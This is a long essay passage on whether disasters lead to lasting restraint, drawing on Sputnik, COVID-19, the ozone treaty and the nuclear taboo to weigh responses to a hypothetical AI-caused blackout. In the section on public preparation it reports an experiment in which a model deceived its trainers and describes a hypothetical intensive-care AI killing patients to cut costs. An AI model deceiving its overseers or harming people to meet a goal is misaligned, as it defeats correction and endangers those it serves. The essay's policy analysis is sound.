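The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The 184-pound metal sphere transmitted beeps and harmed nobody, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. President Eisenhower tried to play down the launch. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on why the country was behind. In December, the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras.

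Within a year of Sputnik, the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. Congress had also passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly a billion dollars over four years, much of it for science, mathematics and languages. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from about $40 million to $134 million in a single year.

NASA spent $145 million in its first fiscal year, 1959, and $744 million in 1961. Spending reached $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4 percent of the federal budget. Sputnik does not explain all of that growth, because the steepest increases followed President Kennedy's decision in 1961 to send astronauts to the Moon, which came soon after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. Enthusiasm for spending faded, as Downs would have expected, and by 1975 NASA's share of the budget was below 1 percent. But the agency,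 its rockets and its engineers remained, so acceleration can become entrenched just as restraint can.

Sputnik is an imperfect guide to an AI disaster because the satellite worked and killed no one, so officials in Washington could call for more spaceflight without having to defend a technology that had just caused deaths. An AI-run cyberattack by a foreign government would be fairly close to Sputnik, since it would show both what the technology could do and who was ahead. If a country's own grid system failed by itself, as in the blackout, calls to catch up would make less sense, though companies could still sell AI as a way to prevent the next failure.

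The attacks of September 11, 2001 show how a real catastrophe can push money and effort in an unhelpful direction. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon went reasonably well, and that the failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration controls. Under pressure to act, Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into a new Department of Homeland Security, but left out the FBI and CIA, which had far more influence over whether an attack happened. The federal government gave local governments money for equipment against chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and officials gave less attention to floods and storms.

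Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, and FEMA responded badly. Birkland cautions that FEMA had started to decline before September 2001, and that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the stronger agency of the 1990s. Still, the country reorganized its disaster response because of the September 2001 attacks and ended up less able to deal with the next disaster. Legislators in a hurry may do the same after an AI disaster, by buying monitoring software for power companies and leaving model developers alone.

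### COVID-19

COVID-19 is the hardest case for anyone who expects a catastrophe to bring restraint. Governments have reported about seven million deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO), which estimates that the real toll was nearly 15 million in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pandemic also closed schools and borders across the world. Yet preventing another pandemic has not become one of the main tasks of government, which suggests that the size of a disaster does not determine the strength of the response.

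People also disagree about what caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The virus may have passed from wild animals to people at a market in Wuhan, China. Many of the first known patients lived near the market, and swabs from its stalls contained genetic material from the virus and from animals that can catch it. The virus may instead have escaped from a laboratory. An institute in Wuhan studied related bat viruses. No one has found an infected animal from the market, and China has withheld records that might settle the question. A WHO advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the evidence favored an animal origin but could not rule out a laboratory leak. American intelligence agencies are divided, and the CIA shifted in January 2025 to favoring a laboratory leak, with low confidence.

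Both explanations pointed to something that governments could restrict. On the animal side, China banned eating most wild land animals in February 2020. It had also banned the wildlife trade in spring 2003, after an outbreak of SARS, a related disease, but by late summer it had allowed the trade again for dozens of species, including the civets that scientists suspected of spreading the virus. The 2020 ban has lasted much longer, although it leaves exceptions for fur and traditional medicine.

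The United States was slow to restrict laboratories after the Covid-19 pandemic. The most disputed work is "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or more dangerous to study it. The government had paused funding for some of these experiments in October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories that killed nobody, and lifted the pause in 2017. After the pandemic, which killed millions, the government took more than five years to announce a comparable pause. In the meantime, Congress barred the health department in 2022 from funding work on potential pandemic viruses in countries such as China, and the White House issued a stricter review policy in 2024.

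That policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a pause on dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to write a replacement policy within 120 days. They missed the deadline. The order mainly controls federal money, so a privately funded laboratory could continue such research. Still, the order suggests Downs was right that issues occasionally revive, since Republicans who blamed a laboratory had kept raising the issue until they had the power to act on it. Restraint that depends on one party's account of a disaster may end when the other party returns to office.

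Meanwhile, many governments responded by building more laboratories. By 2023 the world had 51 operating at the highest biosafety level, with another 18 planned or under construction. Building them is a reasonable way to prepare for new diseases if the virus came from a market, but it adds to the danger if the virus came from a laboratory. Acceleration also did a great deal of good, because government support helped companies develop effective vaccines in less than a year.

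The main international response is the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Governments started negotiating in December 2021, missed a deadline in May 2024 and adopted the text in May 2025. They promised to prepare national prevention plans, manage laboratory risks and share vaccines more fairly. The agreement does not let WHO give countries orders, and it has no penalties. The United States, which had announced in January 2025 that it was leaving WHO, took no part in the final negotiations.

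The delegates also postponed the hardest bargain, over poorer countries' demand for a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for samples of new viruses. They left those terms to an annex that they planned to finish by May 2026. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it. Even on that schedule, the ratifications would have started more than six years after the outbreak.

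American politicians reacted partly against the measures meant to protect people from COVID. By late 2021 more than half the states had passed laws that weakened public health powers, for example by limiting how long officials could impose emergency orders. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, but the Trump administration left it almost unstaffed in 2025. That August the health department canceled nearly $500 million in vaccine projects using mRNA, the technology behind two of the most successful COVID vaccines.

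COVID-19 is weaker evidence about sudden disasters than its death toll might suggest, because it was slow, may have had a natural cause, and could not be blamed on a particular company, as the elixir sulfanilamide poisonings could. People who expect an AI disaster to create lasting restraint can reasonably argue that it would differ in these ways. But seven million reported COVID-19 deaths did not force governments to act, so the argument can't rest on the number of deaths alone.

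### Whether fading matters once a law has passed

Supporters of the first view can reply, citing the drug laws, that it matters little if the reaction fades after a law has passed. Downs himself wrote that programs created during the alarmed stage "almost always persist", and that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention afterward than one the public has never noticed.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this by counting the 2,071 times the American government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, usually during or just after the decade in which the public was most concerned. In the five areas where the paper could compare both sides of the peak, such as education and transportation, the government did not go back to ignoring the problem, and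 activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it.

The study counts closing a strict agency, or replacing it with a lenient one, as government activity. It therefore shows that governments stay involved in a problem, but not that they keep regulating it strictly.

Laws passed after disasters appear to be quietly weakened more often than repealed. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress imposed strict oversight on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018, when the economy was strong and the crisis was ten years past, it kept the law but raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review partly blamed looser supervision. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, California passed a law giving hospitals until 2008 to fix or close buildings that might collapse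 in an earthquake. Repairs were expensive, and legislators later let many hospitals wait until 2020.

Programs not established by law are easier to end. FEMA started Project Impact in 1997 to help communities prepare for disasters. Supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from the February 2001 earthquake, but the Bush administration abolished it that year. Birkland thinks it was easy to abolish because FEMA's director had created it without a mandate from Congress, few local supporters fought for it, and it was too new to have firm evidence of success. A promise that AI companies made to the White House after the blackout would have the same weaknesses.

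The reply therefore refutes the claim that nothing outlasts the news coverage. It works best for rules like the one on double hulls, where Congress wrote the dates into the law, officials could check compliance by looking at a ship, and companies that had complied wanted their rivals to do the same. A law requiring AI developers to take "reasonable precautions" would leave later officials to decide nearly all of how strict it was, after the public had stopped paying attention.

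## The case that a disaster works only where the ground was prepared

The number of deaths doesn't explain why the elixir led to a strict drug law while COVID-19 led to a pandemic agreement without penalties. Fading attention doesn't either, because Americans forgot about the elixir too.

Another explanation is that a disaster's effect depends on what happened in the years before it. If experts already understand the problem, someone has drafted a remedy, and enough powerful people would accept it, a disaster can get it adopted. If not, officials spend the few months of public alarm arguing about what happened and what to do. The same disaster could therefore lead to a lasting limit in one decade but not in another.

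### Kingdon's three streams

In Kingdon's model of policymaking, problems, solutions and politics are three separate "streams", as Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016). Kingdon interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s and concluded that policymaking rarely follows the sequence people tend to imagine, in which officials notice a problem, experts work out solutions, and politicians choose the best one. A solution often exists before anyone in power cares about the problem.

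The problem stream contains everything officials might worry about. They have time for only a fraction of it, and they choose based on many things besides how serious a problem is. A disaster can move a problem to the top of the list, but Kingdon thought the problem would not stay there unless it was "already in the back of people's minds". Attention also tends to last longer when officials know that a solution exists.

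Solutions take much longer to develop. Researchers, congressional staff and interest groups often spend years circulating proposals, criticizing them and narrowing them down to those that seem workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. The politics stream concerns whether the people in power want to act. That can change when an election brings in a government with different beliefs, the national mood shifts, or an industry drops its opposition.

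A policy window opens when the three streams come together, and most windows close before anyone uses them. The people who use them are usually "policy entrepreneurs", who have a favorite solution and look for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon writes that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Senator Kefauver was in this position when thalidomide became a scandal.

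In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) argues that once attention has turned to a problem, it is too late to start work on a solution. The 1938 safety requirement is only a partial exception, because legislators added it to an existing bill, which is much easier than writing a new one.

After the blackout, legislators could quickly require a manual override that engineers had already designed and tested. A limit on training frontier models would be harder, because someone would have to define which models it covered, work out how inspectors could detect a secret training run, and decide what to do about countries that refused to join. If nobody had done this before January, the chance to pass the limit would probably be gone before the work was finished.

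### How a norm spreads

Kingdon's model ends when a government acts. It doesn't explain how people come to think some conduct is wrong, and without that belief there is a law but no norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes this process as a three-stage life cycle, and women's suffrage is one of its main examples.

| Stage | How the norm spreads | Votes for women |
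|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, who campaign to convince others that some behavior is wrong, persuade a first group of states | Campaigners took from 1848 to 1930 to win the vote in 20 countries |
| Cascade | Other states follow because they want to look legitimate, fit in and be well thought of | Some 48 more countries followed within 20 years, even where nobody was campaigning at home |
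| Internalization | Professional training and habit make the norm so familiar that people stop debating it | Few people now discuss whether women should vote |

The cascade begins at a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that this rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm, though they admit that nobody can predict it exactly. It also matters which states have joined, because the norm can't achieve its purpose without certain "critical" ones. A country that neither makes nor uses land mines adds little to a ban on them, so the support of Britain and France, which both made mines, counted for more. About 60 countries backed a ban in May 1997, and more than 120 had signed the treaty by the end of the year.

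Many norms never reach a tipping point. The norm against alcohol didn't, even though its campaigners included many of the people who won votes for women. One possible reason, reported by Finnemore and Sikkink, is that norms seem to spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the path from the act to the harm is short. After the blackout, a norm against leaving AI in sole charge of a grid would fit that description, but a norm against training larger models would not, because the path from a training run to a death in an unheated home is long.

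A disaster can prompt someone to campaign for a new norm. In 1859 Henry Dunant, a businessman from Geneva, saw thousands of wounded soldiers lying untreated after the battle of Solferino in northern Italy. He wrote a book about it and helped found what became the Red Cross, and in 1864 governments adopted the first Geneva Convention, which protected the wounded and those who treated them. Europe had seen many terrible battles that led to no such rule, so Dunant's campaign probably made the difference. He had no plan before Solferino, so some of the preparation can evidently come after a disaster, if the people it moves are willing to work for years.

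### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

The Montreal Protocol is a standard example of an international agreement that followed a shock, and a good case for checking what was ready beforehand.

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and damage crops. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made CFCs a threat to ozone. CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on, and is then free to react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them.

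Some restraint on CFCs began because of a theory that they destroyed ozone, before anyone had measured any loss. Americans bought fewer spray cans, and the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* dates the American government's ban on CFCs in most aerosol products to 1977 and 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden restricted them too. Companies went on using CFCs in refrigerators and foam.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) then organized talks on a treaty. In March 1985, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, 28 countries agreed in Vienna to share information on CFCs and to regulate them if the science justified it, but they set no limits. At the last moment, the United States and its allies introduced a resolution that set 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) recounts that European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic. It passed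 with help from Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands and pressure from Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP.

Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The deadline for a treaty had therefore been set before the news of the ozone hole.

Governments signed the protocol before scientists had firmly tied the ozone hole to CFCs. Richard Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, since it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. At existing emissions, those models predicted no worldwide ozone loss for at least 20 years, and instruments on the ground had recorded less ultraviolet radiation, not more. *Discovery of Antarctic ozone hole announced* instead repeats the popular story that 46 countries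 signed "in direct response" to the paper reporting the hole and the studies that confirmed it.

The hole may still have helped. Benedick called it alarming, and ministers negotiating about ozone can hardly have ignored it. But other pressures were also growing. An environmental group had sued the American government in 1984 to force a decision on further controls. American manufacturers feared strict rules that their European competitors would escape, and in 1986 their trade association accepted the idea of international limits. Some officials in the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position in 1987, but Secretary of State George Shultz supported the negotiators, and Reagan sided with them.

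| Stream | Ready before the discovery of the hole | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A well-known theory of how CFCs destroy ozone | A clear measurement of any loss |
| Solution | A framework for talks, a 1987 deadline and several aerosol bans to copy | Substitutes for many other uses, and agreement on how far to cut |
| Politics | Support from the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries | Support from most of Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union |

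DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, knew which chemicals might replace them, but it had cut back its research around 1980. In 1986 it said that substitutes would take about five years to bring to market and that customers would not pay for them without regulation. The protocol therefore did a lot to create the substitutes, although people often say that DuPont already had profitable ones and that these made the protocol possible. Benedick also recalled that even in 1986 and 1987 few observers believed governments could agree on strong controls. Anyone using Kingdon's model at the time might reasonably have predicted failure.

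The United States and about two dozen other countries signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, and the total later reached 46. They promised to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. In Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017), the atmospheric scientist David Fahey compares this to a brake pedal that would only make the crash a little slower. But governments had also agreed to keep reviewing the science, and in 1990 they decided to phase out CFCs completely.

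Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle fits this history fairly well. Rowland, Molina and Tolba were norm entrepreneurs, and UNEP gave them an organization to work through. The negotiators wrote a kind of tipping point into the protocol, which would take effect only after ratification by at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. This made ratification by the biggest users critical. Members then restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later paid poorer countries to switch. Every country eventually joined.

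The restraint has also survived a violation. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China, where some factories had used it as a cheap ingredient for insulating foam. No government defended the practice. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

The ozone case is therefore good evidence that restraint can last, but much weaker evidence about the effect of disasters, because the ozone hole had no identifiable victims and governments had already started to act.

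### Five conditions for an agreement

An essay on AI warning shots compares the ozone hole with COVID-19 and with the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. It proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a shock. Whether the blackout meets those conditions depends on the agreement's purpose.

| Condition | A safety rule for AI on electricity grids | A limit on frontier AI |
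|---|---|---|
| An existing institution that can bring countries together and draft a treaty | Regulators and grid operators already cooperate across borders | No international body has both the expertise and the trust of the main powers |
| Clear evidence of the cause | The logs show what the system did | Companies could blame one badly designed product |
| Harm that crosses borders | Five countries lost power | The United States and China may have lost nothing |
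| Governments whose interests align | All five want reliable electricity | Each fears that a rival will get ahead |
| A solution ready to use | A manual override | Nobody has tested a way to verify a halt |

Four cases are too few to establish five conditions, though. With more conditions than cases, it is easy to find one that explains any outcome. The essay's cases are also well documented and already popular in debates about AI, so the list may leave out disasters that met every condition and led to nothing. Agreements also don't always bring restraint. The 1986 conventions after Chernobyl require governments to report nuclear accidents and help each other, but not to build fewer reactors.

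Kingdon's model has a similar weakness, because anyone can explain afterwards that a law passed because the streams joined, or failed because one was missing. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 articles that applied the model between 2014 and 2022, but they also report complaints that researchers define its terms inconsistently.

Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes is better evidence that preparation by experts matters, because it covers many events of each kind, including some that led to little change.

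### Whether a disaster is necessary

Preparation might sometimes be enough without a disaster. In the early 1990s, several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind enemy soldiers. Governments adopted a protocol banning these weapons in October 1995. Most accounts treat this as a ban on a weapon that no army had yet used in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had pushed for the protocol, more cautiously describes it as a success achieved before the use of such lasers "became widespread" (ICRC 2026).

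That refutes the claim that restraint always requires a disaster. But armies gave up very little, because the ban covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. They could keep the ones they used for aiming, measuring distances and temporarily dazzling an enemy. The laws of war already condemned weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and new norms tend to spread more easily when they resemble old ones. A disaster might still be necessary for restraint that requires powerful countries to give up something they value.

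The UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the same convention as the laser protocol, are a more demanding test. These weapons can choose and attack targets without a human decision. In September 2026 the convention's 128 member states agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

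The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of talks, they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. They left open whether it would be binding.

No single disaster prompted this decision. Swissinfo reported shortly before the meeting that the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm that anyone had ever used such weapons, although activists say that drones have attacked targets independently in a few cases. Thirteen years of preparation had made the problem well known, produced a draft text and won the support of far more than a third of the world's states. But it had not persuaded the states that build the weapons, and a ban would achieve little without them.

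A massacre by autonomous drones might change their minds. It might also convince their generals that the weapons work.

Supporters of restraint could copy the campaigners against land mines, who gave up on consensus talks and negotiated a separate treaty. The United States refused to join, but the norm against mines spread anyway. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since withdrawn from the treaty because they fear an attack by Russia, which never joined it. Even a norm that spreads widely may not last when a dangerous neighbor stays outside the treaty.

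### What people would need to know before an AI disaster

Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, applies similar reasoning to public opinion. She argues that an event works as a warning only if people already have a picture of the danger that the event would confirm, recognize the connection quickly, and see what to do next.

In Elmore's hypothetical, an AI system that runs intensive care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power failure, while another suspects a faulty software update. A victim's relatives think it was murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still following the case are arguing about end-of-life care.

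Elmore also gives real examples. Many people who worried about AI had expected that everyone would want to stop once a model deceived its trainers. When researchers saw a model do something like this in an experiment at Anthropic, experts argued about whether it was what they had feared, and the expected reaction didn't come. By contrast, ChatGPT's release in 2022 led Elmore to leave a job in another field and begin campaigning. Elmore knew enough about linguistics to have firm expectations about what computers couldn't do. Millions of people without such expectations were also impressed, but most just started using it.

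These examples make the argument plausible, but Elmore goes too far in predicting that the benefit of a disaster will be directly proportional to the work people do beforehand. The public needs to know less in advance when the cause is obvious. Parents in 1937 didn't need a theory of drug regulation to understand that a medicine had poisoned their children.

A public that understands the danger also needs a specific policy to demand. ChatGPT opened a policy window, and governments used it to create AI safety institutes and hold a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, but there they agreed only on a nonbinding declaration. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments prepare for the next window by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, before they have the political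 will to use it. Governments that disagree about the danger might still agree that they should be able to halt development. The same research agenda lists about 400 open questions, including how to monitor the necessary computer chips and what an emergency plan should contain, so the Off Switch was far from ready.

Preparation also doesn't guarantee that the best solution will be adopted. Months before the attacks of September 2001, a commission proposed a homeland security department broadly like the one that later absorbed FEMA, which suggests that a ready plan can be the wrong one.

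### Where the three views part

People who expect one disaster to be enough, people who expect the reaction to fade or backfire, and people who stress preparation can agree on most of this history, but they disagree about four things.

The case depends partly on how the strongest taboos on weapons began. If the bombing of Hiroshima or the first large gas attack of 1915 was enough to make later leaders hold back, a single event can create lasting restraint. If campaigners built those taboos over decades, or extended older rules against poison, an AI disaster would create lasting restraint only if similar foundations already existed or people built them afterward.

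They also disagree about whether accidents lead to limits on a technology itself or only on its hazards, as with double-hulled tankers. People who fear superintelligence need a limit on the technology itself.

Competition is another point of dispute, because a country that wants to hold back may be afraid to do so alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally. A warning shot may convince both that the catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but this makes leading and following worse by the same amount, so each still prefers to lead. The exception is a shock severe enough that governments change the rewards, for example by making developers liable for the damage. Optimists have to believe either that governments would do this or that real rivals are less single-minded than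 those in the model.

Finally, people might not blame AI, or might blame it without drawing any wider conclusion. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that many people are still waiting for more evidence partly because the harms AI causes now are so different from those it might cause later. A family that lost someone in the blackout would know that an AI system had turned off the heating, but might still see no connection with a company training a more capable model on another continent.

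## Whether Hiroshima created the nuclear taboo

The atomic bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people almost immediately, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. An intuitive explanation for this restraint is that leaders saw what the bomb did to a city and decided that nobody should do it again.

But the American public did not react to Hiroshima that way, and neither did the American military.

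### How Americans saw the bomb in 1945

Shortly after the war, 85 percent of Americans told pollsters they approved of the bombings, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). A November 1945 poll offered more choices, and *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) compares its results with answers from 2015.

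| What the United States should have done | November 1945 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped both bombs, as it did | 53.5% | 28.5% |
| Quickly used many more before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.9% |
| Demonstrated the bomb over an unpopulated area | 13.8% | 31.6% |
| Used no atomic bombs | 4.5% | 14.4% |

In 1945, more Americans wanted extra bombs dropped than wanted a demonstration or no bombs at all. Hiroshima had shown them that the weapon worked, and most of them believed it had ended a terrible war.

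American bombers had already killed on this scale in March 1945, when they burned much of Tokyo and killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist who has traced the history of the taboo, finds that most American leaders saw the atomic bombings as a continuation of what they were already doing. The air force's early plans for the next war included dropping atomic bombs on enemy cities. In an October 1945 study, it concluded that the bomb had not changed "our basic concept of the strategic air offensive".

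Officials wanted people to keep seeing the bomb as an ordinary weapon. When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, they worried that people would compare the bomb with poison gas, which President Roosevelt had publicly denounced in 1943. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, helped play down the evidence, telling a Senate committee that doctors considered radiation sickness "a very pleasant way to die".

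Ignorance only partly explains why the American public remained largely untroubled by atomic bombs until the 1950s. In August 1946 the *New Yorker* gave an entire issue to John Hersey's account of six people who had survived Hiroshima, and the issue sold out.

### How the taboo grew

The bombings troubled President Harry Truman, who had ordered them. On August 10, the day after Nagasaki, he stopped further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that he couldn't bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. He later refused to give the military custody of the bombs and put them under a civilian agency instead. Only the president could authorize their use. But he also began a huge buildup of nuclear weapons and made them central to American defense.

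The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for countries to eliminate atomic weapons. In 1948 a UN commission defined a new category, "weapons of mass destruction", that included atomic, chemical and biological weapons. This put the bomb in the same class as poison gas, the comparison American officials had feared.

The Korean War was the first test. In November 1950, with Chinese troops driving the Americans back, Truman told reporters that use of the bomb was under active consideration. The British prime minister flew to Washington in alarm. Truman recoiled from using it, but he also had practical reasons not to, since Korea had few good targets and his generals wanted to save a limited stockpile for a war in Europe. So Korea is weak evidence of a taboo in 1950. It mattered more as a precedent, which worried the next group of American military chiefs.

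President Eisenhower's administration tried to reverse the precedent. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The word "taboo" was already in use that month, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the government had to "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons".

The public turned against nuclear weapons after a test in 1954. On March 1, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The blast was about two and a half times as powerful as expected and roughly a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was some 80 miles away, outside the zone that the Americans had told ships to avoid. White ash fell on its 23 crewmen for hours. They came home with burns and radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September.

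Japanese shoppers learned that radioactive tuna had reached the markets. Housewives in Tokyo started a petition against hydrogen bombs, and more than 30 million people, about a third of the population, had signed it by August 1955. That month, campaigners held a world conference in Hiroshima against nuclear weapons. Survivors of the two bombings formed a national organization a year later.

An accident that killed one fisherman did more to start a mass movement than two bombings that killed more than 100,000 people, partly because American occupation authorities had restricted discussion of the bombings in Japan. Citizens of Hiroshima broke occupation rules when they held the first rally openly demanding abolition of the bomb, in October 1949. Elsewhere, people could think of Hiroshima's victims as enemies in a war that was over, but fallout from tests could reach anyone. By July 1953, scientists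 had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in milk products. The tests also continued for years, so people kept getting new reasons to worry.

The movement spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and humanitarian, warned radio audiences about radioactivity in 1957, and protesters sailed into test zones. Tannenwald credits campaigners with changing how people thought of the bomb, from a very large explosive to something more like a poison. By the mid-1950s, most Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first.

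Soviet propaganda also helped create the taboo. In 1950 a petition to ban the bomb, organized by a communist-led peace council, attracted 500 million signatures. The Soviet Union had more conventional forces than the United States and relied less on nuclear weapons, so a ban on using them would have weakened it less. Washington might have dismissed this as propaganda if scientists, churches and neutral governments had not been making similar arguments.

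By the late 1950s Eisenhower and Dulles had largely given up resisting the nuclear taboo. Dulles concluded in 1957 that world opinion would not accept nuclear weapons in local wars, and in 1958 Eisenhower said that the new hydrogen bombs were not as powerful as world opinion. Both men were adapting to other people's beliefs. Neither shared the taboo, and Dulles still expected it to disappear eventually.

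Countries without nuclear weapons then made the pressure harder to avoid. As former colonies joined the UN, governments outside both Cold War alliances gained a majority in the General Assembly. From 1961 they passed resolutions that equated using nuclear weapons with crimes against humanity. The resolutions were not legally binding, but the nuclear powers had to keep justifying their position. In 1967 the United States accepted its first legal limit on using the weapons when it joined an agreement that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone.

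In terms of the norm life cycle, the campaigners were norm entrepreneurs, though they never won over the critical states completely.

### Cuba, the test ban and Vietnam

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days it came close to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Within a year the two governments had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water. Some people hope a similar near miss would make AI developers more cautious.

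The Cuban missile crisis probably helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already been negotiating for years and had paused their tests in 1958 under public pressure. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo was largely established by the beginning of the 1960s. In this account, the crisis made the American and Soviet governments more willing to write down an understanding they were already approaching.

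The test ban was also limited. It greatly reduced fallout, the public's main complaint, but the two countries moved their tests underground and kept building weapons. The world's arsenals grew until 1986, when they contained about 70,000 warheads. So the taboo on using nuclear weapons has coexisted with an enormous buildup of them.

The Vietnam War tested the taboo again. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara found the use of nuclear weapons largely unthinkable. Rusk later wrote that if the United States had used them, it would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations. In 1967 four scientists who advised the government studied whether small nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam, and concluded that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage and might do great political damage. When the American commander in Vietnam began contingency planning for nuclear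 use in early 1968, President Johnson had the work stopped.

### What Hiroshima contributed

Hiroshima played a modest part in creating the nuclear taboo. The bombing left Truman with a horror of nuclear weapons, and he set up the arrangements that kept them apart from other weapons. Survivors and photographs also gave the later antinuclear movement evidence, without which campaigners would have been warning about something nobody had seen. The city's monuments and annual ceremonies have since kept the memory alive, somewhat as a religion does.

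Hiroshima could not have made people see the bomb as a forbidden weapon, because it also gave them reason to see it as a successful one. The generals who wanted to use the bomb again and the scientists who wanted to ban it both drew on Hiroshima. The campaigners' view that it should be forbidden prevailed only after another decade of argument, and after radioactive fallout had reached people's food. The outcome was also partly luck. Tannenwald suggests that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

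So Hiroshima was not sufficient to create the taboo, but it is harder to say whether it was necessary. If the United States had not used the bomb in 1945, it might have first used one in Korea, against an opponent whose ally also had the bomb, and a general nuclear war might have followed. Or the fallout from testing might have frightened people just as much without Hiroshima.

### Other reasons for not using the bomb

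All this assumes that a taboo has stopped leaders from using nuclear weapons. They might have held back for other reasons, in which case the growth of antinuclear feeling would matter less.

Fear of retaliation, the simplest alternative explanation, accounts for much of the nuclear restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, but not for restraint in wars against countries that couldn't retaliate. In 1982, Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands without using nuclear weapons, although some British ships had sailed with nuclear depth charges aboard and Argentina had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally to protect it. Deterrence also fits the timing poorly. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, and the strategic stalemate with the Soviet Union began to restrain it only after a tentative taboo had formed.

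However, Britain had little use for a nuclear weapon in the Falklands, which suggests that countries may instead have held back because nuclear weapons are not much good for winning wars. They destroy what an army wants to capture and leave radiation where its own soldiers have to go. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American planners looked at using small nuclear weapons against Iraqi troops and found that seriously damaging even one armored division in the desert would take a considerable number of them.

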